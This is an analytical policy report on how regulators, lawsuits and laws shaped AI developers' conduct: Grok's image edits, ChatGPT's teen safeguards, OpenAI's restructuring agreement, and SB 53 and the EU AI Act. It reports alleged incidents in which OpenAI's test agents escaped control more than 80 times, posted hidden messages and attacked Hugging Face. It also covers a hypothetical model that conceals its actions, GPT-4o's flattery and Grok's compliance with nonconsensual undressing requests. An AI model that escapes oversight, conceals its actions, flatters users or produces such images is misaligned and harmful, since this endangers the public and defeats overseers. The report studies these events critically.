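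Governments reacted almost at once. On 2 January, India gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about obscene images. Musk's first public comment that day was a laughing emoji, but on 3 January he said that users who made illegal content would face consequences. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself.

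X first restricted image generation through Grok's account on 8 January, limiting it to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still digitally undress people in photos. Malaysia and Indonesia then blocked Grok, Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the Philippines also blocked Grok. On 14 January X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, anywhere in the world. It also promised to stop users from generating such images by other means where the images were illegal.

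Journalists began testing these promises immediately. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis, although it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still made sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes how a reporter for The Verge got Grok to remove his clothes in photographs for free, and on the website without an account.

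Nine Reuters reporters ran the most systematic test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other to Grok and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. With so few requests, the drop from 82 to 67 per cent could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time.

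That comparison shows that xAI had no technical need to allow such images. Its main rivals already followed the norm, so critics were asking xAI to meet an existing standard, which is easier to demand than a new one. xAI never conceded the point to Reuters and repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

Some later changes went further. In October 2026 Ofcom reported that xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, had restricted revealing images of real people on the separate Grok service in January, and had since blocked UK users from making or viewing pornography with it. The January date for the restriction on revealing images is hard to reconcile with the Reuters reporters' results, because some of them were in the UK and the group was still getting sexualised images late that month. Either the restriction didn't stop every such image or it started a little later.

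### How long did the changes take?

The table below measures time from the lawsuit in the chatbot cases and from India's order in the Grok case. The last column shows when a change reached users or when outsiders saw it working. The change may not have solved the problem.

| Change | Days until announced | Days until in the product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: parental controls | 7 | 34 |
| ChatGPT: software that guesses a user's age | 21 | 147 |
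| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for minors | 372 | 399 |
| Grok's public account: no revealing edits | 12 | Mostly in place by day 20 |
| Grok in private use: blocks where such images are illegal | 12 | Reporters still got images on day 26 |

These intervals are short compared with the three and a half years between the 2023 pause letter and Anthropic's 14-day wait. But the change that lost a company a whole group of users took more than a year, while an optional setting took a month. Counting from the lawsuit also understates how long the companies took, since parents seldom sue until months after a death.

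### Why did the companies move?

The people harmed were identifiable and had evidence. Chatbots keep a written record of what they tell each user, so Raine's parents could quote the conversations. Grok published its images, so outsiders could count them, much as they can use the chemical industry's emissions reports. X then stopped most of the images outsiders could count, but many that they could not count continued. The inequality about empty words roughly predicts this, because a company has less to lose from harm that nobody can detect.

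Officials also had laws they could use straight away. As Taylor, Friedman and Matelis note in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026), the eight states did not wait for federal AI rules. The states accused OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children at risk, a familiar kind of claim under consumer law. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block the site, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

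A gap in British law helps show how much legal power mattered. Ofcom could investigate X, but said it could not investigate how the separate Grok service created illegal images, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026). X's public account improved first, which fits the idea that companies respond to legal power. But everyone could see the images on that account, so publicity could also explain why it improved first. xAI later restricted the separate service too, after talks with a regulator that doubted its powers over that service. xAI may have expected Parliament to close the gap.

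Actual penalties can't explain the changes, because xAI made most of them before any regulator had reached a finding on the images. In mid-October Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. But national blocks took users away immediately, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted theirs after X announced its restrictions. The pornography block that xAI agreed with Ofcom applies only to people with UK internet addresses. If xAI had come to believe such a safeguard was right, it would probably have applied it in other countries too.

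In the United States, both parties supported action. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) describes the eight states that sued OpenAI in October as bipartisan, and 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI about Grok. This support did not extend to foreign regulators. When the European Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025 over its verification badges, the White House called the fine an attack on free speech, according to El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026).

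Most of the remedies left the companies' main business unchanged. xAI can sell Grok without letting it edit photos to put people in bikinis, and OpenAI can give teenagers a more cautious ChatGPT without changing the adult version. Character.AI gave up more, though it said minors made up less than a tenth of its users.

### Did the companies keep the designs that caused the harm?

Critics say the companies treated only the symptoms. Oregon's complaint argues that OpenAI deliberately built ChatGPT to hook users by making it talk like a person and tell them what they want to hear. On this view, a hotline link does little good if the same product encourages a lonely teenager to confide in it for hours. The complaint also cites Altman's remark that some young people rely on ChatGPT too much, and says that OpenAI responded to reports of danger by pursuing the youth market further.

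The same objection applies to Grok. X's first restriction left the abusive feature available to users who paid. Later restrictions banned certain clothes and poses, but people who post a photograph on X still seem to have no say in whether a stranger edits it. A European Commission spokesperson said that limiting such images was not enough and that X had to get rid of them completely. On 26 January, the Commission opened its own investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or only needs to enforce the rules it has.

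The critics are largely right about Grok but only partly right about ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite protests from people attached to the model, although it said that few still chose it. Raine had used GPT-4o, which was notorious for flattering its users. Routing distressed users to a more cautious model also changes the conversation, not just the warnings around it. But OpenAI's evidence that inappropriate replies have become rarer comes from its own measurements, and the Common Sense results give little reason to accept those measurements without verification.

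A narrow fix can still prevent a death, and campaigners can obtain and check one more easily than a redesign. This is probably why companies offer narrow fixes first and why the complaints continue afterwards.

### What is different about catastrophic risks?

A catastrophe that hasn't happened yet has no victims who can sue and no chat log linking it to a particular model. Any developer might cause it, so each can say that the others are just as dangerous. Slowing training would also affect a developer's whole business, unlike adding an age limit. And the usual sequence of harm, lawsuit and repair doesn't work if the first disaster is too large to recover from.

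The attack on Hugging Face falls between a visible harm to users and a catastrophic risk, because it had an identifiable victim and investigators traced it to one company's agents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. OpenAI's pauses after the attack suggest that a catastrophic risk can prompt changes as a visible harm does once a smaller accident makes it concrete, but those changes come only after the accident.

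State officials have also added demands about future risks to lawsuits about present harm. Idaho's complaint cites both the loss of loved ones and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The October suits ask for limits on models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that those models follow human values. Texas wants a court-approved independent evaluator to review and approve every new OpenAI model before anyone in the state can use it, which is more than the White House Accord requires of any company.

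A judge may well think that such orders go far beyond what a consumer-protection case about teenagers can justify. They would also cost OpenAI much more than parental controls did. The company has strong reasons to settle the claims about children quickly and fight the rest for years.

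## What happens when an outside body holds legal power over a developer?

In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety terms that OpenAI's first plan for reorganising itself had left out. They could do so because OpenAI needed them not to object to the reorganisation. The states that sued OpenAI over harm to teenagers are in a weaker position, because they have to win in court before they can make the company do anything.

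### Why could two state officials hold up the deal?

A charity has no owners. Its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose, and if they don't, the people it exists to help usually can't sue. The law makes a state official responsible for enforcing that duty instead. OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit whose purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI, OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which here meant "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California also had authority because OpenAI was based there and held charitable assets in the state.

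In 2019 OpenAI's board created a for-profit company, which the nonprofit controlled, to raise money for computing power. A cap limited what investors could earn, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. These rights could be worth a lot of money, so the directors could not give them away. An attorney general who thought they were doing so could ask a court to stop them.

OpenAI was also in a hurry. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California, explains that its unusual structure had kept many potential investors away. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on OpenAI changing the structure soon. The attorneys general could therefore put pressure on OpenAI just by taking their time. Private critics lacked this power. When Elon Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, asked California for permission to sue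 on the state's behalf, the state refused.

### From the first plan to the reversal

In January 2024 the consumer group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether OpenAI should keep its nonprofit status, according to Insurance Journal's *Group Wants California AG to Investigate OpenAI's Nonprofit Status* (2024). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October after news that OpenAI planned to convert.

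OpenAI announced its plan anyway on 27 December 2024. It would turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

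In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Attorney General Bonta to block the restructuring, value the charity's assets and give them to independent charities. The same month, a coalition called Not For Private Gain, which included former OpenAI employees, wrote to both attorneys general and argued that the nonprofit should stay in control.

The coalition could cite OpenAI's own commitments. OpenAI's charter had promised that it would stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and start helping it. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". A nonprofit that only ran health and education projects could not have kept either commitment.

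On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later its lawyers answered the petition, writing that it was "just not true" that OpenAI was contemplating a conversion. This was accurate by then, but the petition dated from 9 April, when the December plan was still in place. The lawyers also quoted a court brief in which former employees, supporting Musk's lawsuit, had called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard". OpenAI did not defend the plan it had dropped and wrote as though nonprofit control had never been in doubt, much as the theory of rhetorical entrapment predicts.

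The lawyers said the board had decided after consulting civic leaders and engaging with both attorneys general. Delaware's announcement credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. That both sides mention the same talks is some evidence that the talks mattered, although officials like to claim credit and a company under review has reason to flatter its reviewers. Musk had also offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February. OpenAI called the bid a sham, but it may have made a low price for the nonprofit's rights harder to defend.

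### What did OpenAI agree to?

OpenAI signed an agreement with the California Attorney General's Office (2025) on 27 October, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection on very similar terms the next day. Several of the agreement's 28 clauses could affect what OpenAI does with its models.

Clause 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. This goes further than OpenAI's position in May, when its lawyers said the directors would have to balance the two.

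Under clauses 9 to 11, a contract must give the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. The committee can order safeguards, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

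Suppose a new model scores just below the High threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, but testers notice that it sometimes hides what it is doing. OpenAI's managers could release it without violating the framework. The committee could still stop the release, and its members could not consider lost sales as a reason to allow it. This partly fixes a weakness in the framework, which lets top management decide which safeguards are sufficient.

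Clauses 17 to 19 require the company and the nonprofit to give outsiders information. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available to meet it every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its right to appoint the company's directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. This notice requirement doesn't include a veto, but it leaves enough time to go to court.

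The state can enforce the agreement, unlike the White House commitments. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the public is not a party to it, so campaigners who think OpenAI has broken it can only complain to the attorney general. Bonta also had California's economy to bargain for. The preamble praises OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and the first clause keeps its headquarters in California.

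### What did the campaign win, and what did it lose?

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the December plan and the outcome on eight points. The coalition had campaigned against the plan, so it had reason both to show that it had succeeded and to keep up the pressure.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
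| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit control | Yes, over management | No | Safety and security decisions; appoints directors, and can remove them |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes | No | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 agreed conditions |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
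| Promise to stop and assist a safer rival | Yes | No by default | Yes, as part of the charter |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profit above the caps | About 9 to 19 per cent, nothing above the caps | 26 per cent and a right to more shares, nothing above the caps |
| Philanthropy | Little | Health care, education and science | Health, and protection against AI risks |

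On paper, the agreement improves on the December plan in every row except the one on AGI. Compared with the old structure, though, the nonprofit mostly kept part of what it already had. Under Clause 11, for example, the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so the agreement protected an existing power that the December plan had put at risk.

The first column also flatters the old structure, since the staff had overturned the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in 2023.

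The nonprofit's financial gain was smaller than it looks. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in October, compared with a rumoured $30 billion in January, but the company's value had also risen, to about $500 billion. At that value, a stake of 9 to 19 per cent would have been worth roughly $45 billion to $95 billion. The nonprofit also gave up all profit above the caps, which could have been enormous if OpenAI built AGI. The coalition could not say whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps.

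The nonprofit's loss of control over AGI matters more for conduct. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. That exclusion is gone, and the nonprofit now has only its ordinary powers over safety decisions and directors. The coalition thought the old arrangement would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. Altman's promise to the Senate was among the clearest OpenAI had made, and OpenAI dropped the part that would probably have cost it the most to keep.

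### Can the nonprofit say no to its own company?

At the time of the agreement, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreement requires that, within a year, the nonprofit have a second director who is not on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards must supervise themselves, thinking only of the mission in one meeting and partly of shareholders in the next. The agreement tries to address this with annual training on their duties, which seems a weak remedy.

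Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in a year. A director who often blocks launches might soon be voted out. The nonprofit will get extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worried that this could bias the safety committee towards speed, since the nonprofit it serves would profit from growth.

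Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. In 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, another coalition, wrote to Bonta about shares that Altman, the director Adam D'Angelo and others held in the chipmaker Cerebras, which does business with OpenAI. ArcaMax quotes the letter as calling these holdings "evidence of self-dealing". This is an allegation, and owning shares in a supplier does not prove that anyone acted improperly. But OpenAI had named D'Angelo as an independent director in its letter to California, so the complaint raises the question of how strictly OpenAI applies that term.

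The Not For Private Gain coalition called the result a substantial improvement on the original December plan, while Public Citizen called it "impermissible". Both could be right, because Public Citizen was comparing the result with what it thought charity law required, not with the earlier plan.

### Did the committee use its powers in 2026?

The agreement changed OpenAI's organisation, but it is unclear whether it changed the company's conduct, because little is known about what the committee did when models became dangerous. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee ordered these steps or management chose them.

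Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman in a letter on 9 September when the committee had learned of the breaches by OpenAI's agents, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations (Blumenthal (2026)). He asked for answers by 24 September, but a senator writing alone can't force a company to reply. He also described the committee's job as making recommendations, which understates its powers under the agreement.

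He is right to ask about timing. According to researchers he cites, OpenAI may have known by June that its agents were posting messages on an abandoned German website, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The committee was a poor safeguard if it knew this in June and did nothing, and if nobody told it, its approval right covered only what managers chose to show it. The coalition had warned in 2025 that part-time directors could not supervise a company of thousands without full-time staff of their own.

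The agreement also seems designed for a different kind of accident. Clause 11 grants the power to halt a release, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. Clause 9 does extend the committee's oversight to model development, so the committee could probably have demanded a more secure test environment, but only if it had known that the existing one was leaking.

The first annual report was due around the end of October 2026, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published it. Readers might not learn much about the committee even from a report published on time. Clause 17 requires evidence of progress towards the mission, but OpenAI chooses what counts as progress, and nobody outside the company has to check the evidence.

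### California takes OpenAI to court

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Officials from 15 states also demanded more openness from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

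California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it watched its tests closely. No court has ruled on these allegations.

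California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

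The state describes that engagement differently, saying OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, the meetings in clause 18 did not achieve much. OpenAI had promised to work with the state before each meeting so that the state received "timely information" about the company's operations, but a year later the state complained in court that it could not find out what had happened.

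California sued under unfair competition and public nuisance law rather than charity law, and the opening pages of the complaint do not mention the 2025 agreement. One likely reason is that the agreement mostly settles who makes decisions about safety and for what reasons. It contains no standard for how secure a test environment must be. The closest is clause 12, a promise to keep taking measures to reduce risks "to teens and others", which OpenAI could claim to have met with almost any measure. A law against misleading the public fits the facts better, because the state can compare OpenAI's public statements about its monitoring with what happened.

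The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants would owe up to $400,000 between them, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count far more violations, such as one for each person OpenAI misled. Even so, a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine. One defendant is the nonprofit, so part of any penalty would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect.

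Bonta had political reasons to sue, even though California had financial reasons not to. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that AI investment, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The agreement evidently did not make Bonta much more lenient toward OpenAI.

### Asking a judge to stop development

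Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who has no charity to supervise in this dispute, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under consumer protection law and on grounds such as negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The suit was about harm to users, but in September the state also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

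Pusateri replied that OpenAI had paused training in September, and added that any rules should apply to the whole industry. A voluntary pause can help a company in court, because a judge has less reason to order something the company says it is already doing. But OpenAI could end its own pause at any time, whereas it would need the court to lift an injunction.

On 12 November, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI. They want a San Francisco court to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Like California, they rely on the state's unfair competition law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic,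 Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include building AGI and having AI systems improve themselves.

| Action | Legal basis | Demand | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and Delaware, 2025 | Supervision of charities | Conditions on the restructuring | OpenAI agreed |
| Florida against OpenAI | Consumer protection, negligence, nuisance | No new models without outside oversight | Awaiting a decision |
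| Four nonprofits against five developers | Unfair competition | No system above each developer's current best | No ruling |
| California against OpenAI | Unfair competition, nuisance | Changed practices, penalties, repayment of profits | No ruling |

Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25 per cent chance of disaster. The complaint also cites a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. This uses rhetorical entrapment in court, where a judge can't ignore the quotations as easily as a company can. It may also lead executives to keep their worries private, which would leave the public worse informed.

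Unlike Attorney General Bonta, private plaintiffs such as the nonprofits normally have to show that they lost money or property to sue under California's unfair competition law. Their demand is also very broad. A freeze at each company's current best model would keep today's leader in front indefinitely, and it would not bind Chinese developers or any American company outside the suit. Someone would also have to decide when one model is more capable than another.

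The suit is still worth watching because the four nonprofits, unlike the writers who settled with Anthropic over pirated books, are making a legal demand that threatens the whole business. Winning even a narrower order, such as one requiring outside tests before the next training run, would be strong evidence that legal power can change what developers do on the matters they care about most.

### What did the norm add to the law?

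OpenAI's restructuring shows fairly clearly that legal power can change a developer's plans when norms alone have not. Neither the charter OpenAI had had for years nor Public Citizen's January 2024 complaint stopped the company from announcing the December plan. It changed course only after two officials who could block the deal became involved. The rule in clause 8 came later, after months of negotiation in which OpenAI needed the officials' consent.

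The norm also shaped what the attorneys general bargained for. Charity law allows a nonprofit to sell an asset for a fair price and spend the money on good works. When nonprofit health providers became businesses in the 1990s, a precedent the petitioners cited, the conversions often created a new foundation with a large endowment. The attorneys general could have settled for the same here, with a bigger stake for the nonprofit and more grants for hospitals, but they bargained over who could halt a model. That made sense only because OpenAI had said publicly for a decade that its purpose was safe AGI for everyone. A lawyer in Jennings's office called OpenAI's adoption of the charter "one of the key concessions".

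It is less certain how much credit the campaigners deserve. Jennings says she had focused on the safety mission and nonprofit control since her review began, six months before the coalition's letter. The letters may have made her firmer or supplied details, but she would have had OpenAI's founding promises to consider anyway.

No other leading American developer is controlled by a charity, so officials can't reach a bargain like 2025's with Google, Meta or Anthropic. They can still use consumer law, under which a company's own statements matter. California's claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what the company said about its testing. The state could still bring a nuisance suit against a developer that had said nothing about its testing, but it would find deception much harder to prove.

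## Does turning a norm into law change what developers do?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on laws that are much older than chatbots. Legislators have also written laws specifically for AI developers, which require some practices that used to be voluntary, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. Europe's AI Act and California's SB 53 matter most so far. Companies have written new documents to comply with them, but cases where either law changed how a company tested a model or delayed its release are much harder to find.

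### How did Europe turn promises into duties?

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Every company that supplies such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Companies with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, so the law covers safety as well as disclosure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

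The Act states the safety duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on the drafts, and developers also had their own workshops with the experts.

Campaigners lost ground on human rights when the third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that companies had to assess to a list of risks they could choose to consider. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) write in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the Code's drafters diluted it at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. Their criticism is fair on rights but too harsh on the safety chapter. Some large developers objected to outside evaluation, but the chapter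 still requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test an advanced model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. Signatories must also send a risk report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

This is close to what the coalition in the invented example wanted. But the company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can launch a model that worries the evaluators.

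OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign either. Companies that refuse must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and the Commission warned that they could expect more questions.

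xAI's partial signature fits its conduct in the United States. In December 2025 it sued to block a separate California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company seems to have objected more to revealing its data than to promising to assess catastrophic risks, perhaps because outsiders can check more easily whether a data summary exists than whether a risk assessment is any good.

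### What did California drop, and what did it keep?

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Liberal.gr, citing TechCrunch, says he objected that it applied strict standards to large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He set up a working group of experts instead, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, drew on the group's recommendations for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

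| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety framework | Write it, publish it and follow it | Write it, publish it and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
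| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, mainly staff who work on the gravest risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation that causes serious harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

Most of the rules that California dropped would have constrained developers against their will. The remaining rules mostly require disclosure. SB 53 regulates conduct in one way, by requiring a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer writes that framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons.

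Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law could not stop Anthropic from weakening the promise, but it did require the company to explain any important change publicly.

Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047 after it was amended and endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. On SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Newsom, without naming the bill, that a company meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with California's. Lawmakers had removed an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits from SB 53 and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties to $500 million. The requirement to write down safety rules stayed in both bills, probably because the largest developers had already promised to do so.

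New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It still differs by giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and creating an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has legislated on audits, which California left out. An audit requirement could change developers' behaviour more than another duty to publish a framework would, if the auditor can see how the company works and doesn't depend on it for future business.

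### How do developers bargain over a law?

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 policy experts from universities, government and civil society about industry influence in the United States. They focused on regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. This definition excludes accurate technical advice that a company gives a legislator, as well as bad laws that the industry did not influence.

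Fifteen of the 17 experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others, or supply the standards and measurements that regulators then adopt. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying. Ten said that companies influence academic research, and nine said that companies control what information officials receive.

Safety frameworks are a good example of the first. Developers invented them, and both the EU and California then built their laws around them. This might be capture, because a law that starts from company practice is unlikely to require much that companies don't already do. It might also be sensible lawmaking, since officials had few other tested models to copy. Under the study's definition, whether it counts as capture depends on whether the public would have been better off with a different law, which is hard to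 establish.

The interviews show how common experts think these methods are, but not how often they work. None of the 17 experts represented the industry. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of capture methods in 100 news articles, but say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. One of the arguments that companies and governments used most often was that regulation stifles innovation.

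Encode, a three-person non-profit, worked on SB 53. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer there, said that OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill. OpenAI replied that the subpoena was part of its legal fight with Elon Musk and that it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Fortune (2025) reported that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so was possibly "a risk to my whole career". The subpoena didn't stop the bill, which Newsom had already signed when Calvin went public. But answering a large company's lawyers can take time that such a small group would otherwise spend on the next bill.

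### Why would a company want a law that binds its rivals?

In the inequality about empty words, changing conduct costs a developer less once every developer has to do the same. A company that already runs the tests gains even more, because its own costs hardly change while its rivals' rise. Anthropic had published the first safety framework two years before SB 53, so the law required little new from it. When it endorsed the bill, it framed the same argument in terms of the public interest, saying that without a legal requirement developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete.

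OpenAI has also called for binding rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its proposal for a federal law, says the world needs more than voluntary commitments and individual company policies. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the company may be acting partly to prevent a catastrophe. Another suspected motive is protecting itself from competition, since new entrants would find the same rules harder to afford.

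That suspicion fits the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory of capture, in which established companies support strict rules because the rules keep competitors out. But Wei and colleagues found that their experts worried mainly about weak regulation or none. Keeping competitors out might be a reason to support future rules, but it is a poor explanation for supporting SB 53 as it stands, since the law mostly spares smaller developers.

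A company may also prefer a single federal law that it helped design over many state laws that it had no part in writing. OpenAI's proposal would replace state AI laws with federal ones. Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank's annotated copy of the proposal, warns that Congress could remove the state laws quickly, while the federal system would take years to build. It also notes that the proposal doesn't define "severe risk", a term on which several of its duties depend, and that the proposal expects a government testing centre to develop the missing measurements with the companies it would test. Supporting regulation in this form requires little of a company until someone writes the definitions.

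### What changed after the duties began?

The clearest change is in developers' documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, exists mainly to satisfy California's law and the European Code. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risks, which OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework did not. It defines severe harm with numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and describes how staff should investigate incidents and decide which ones to report.

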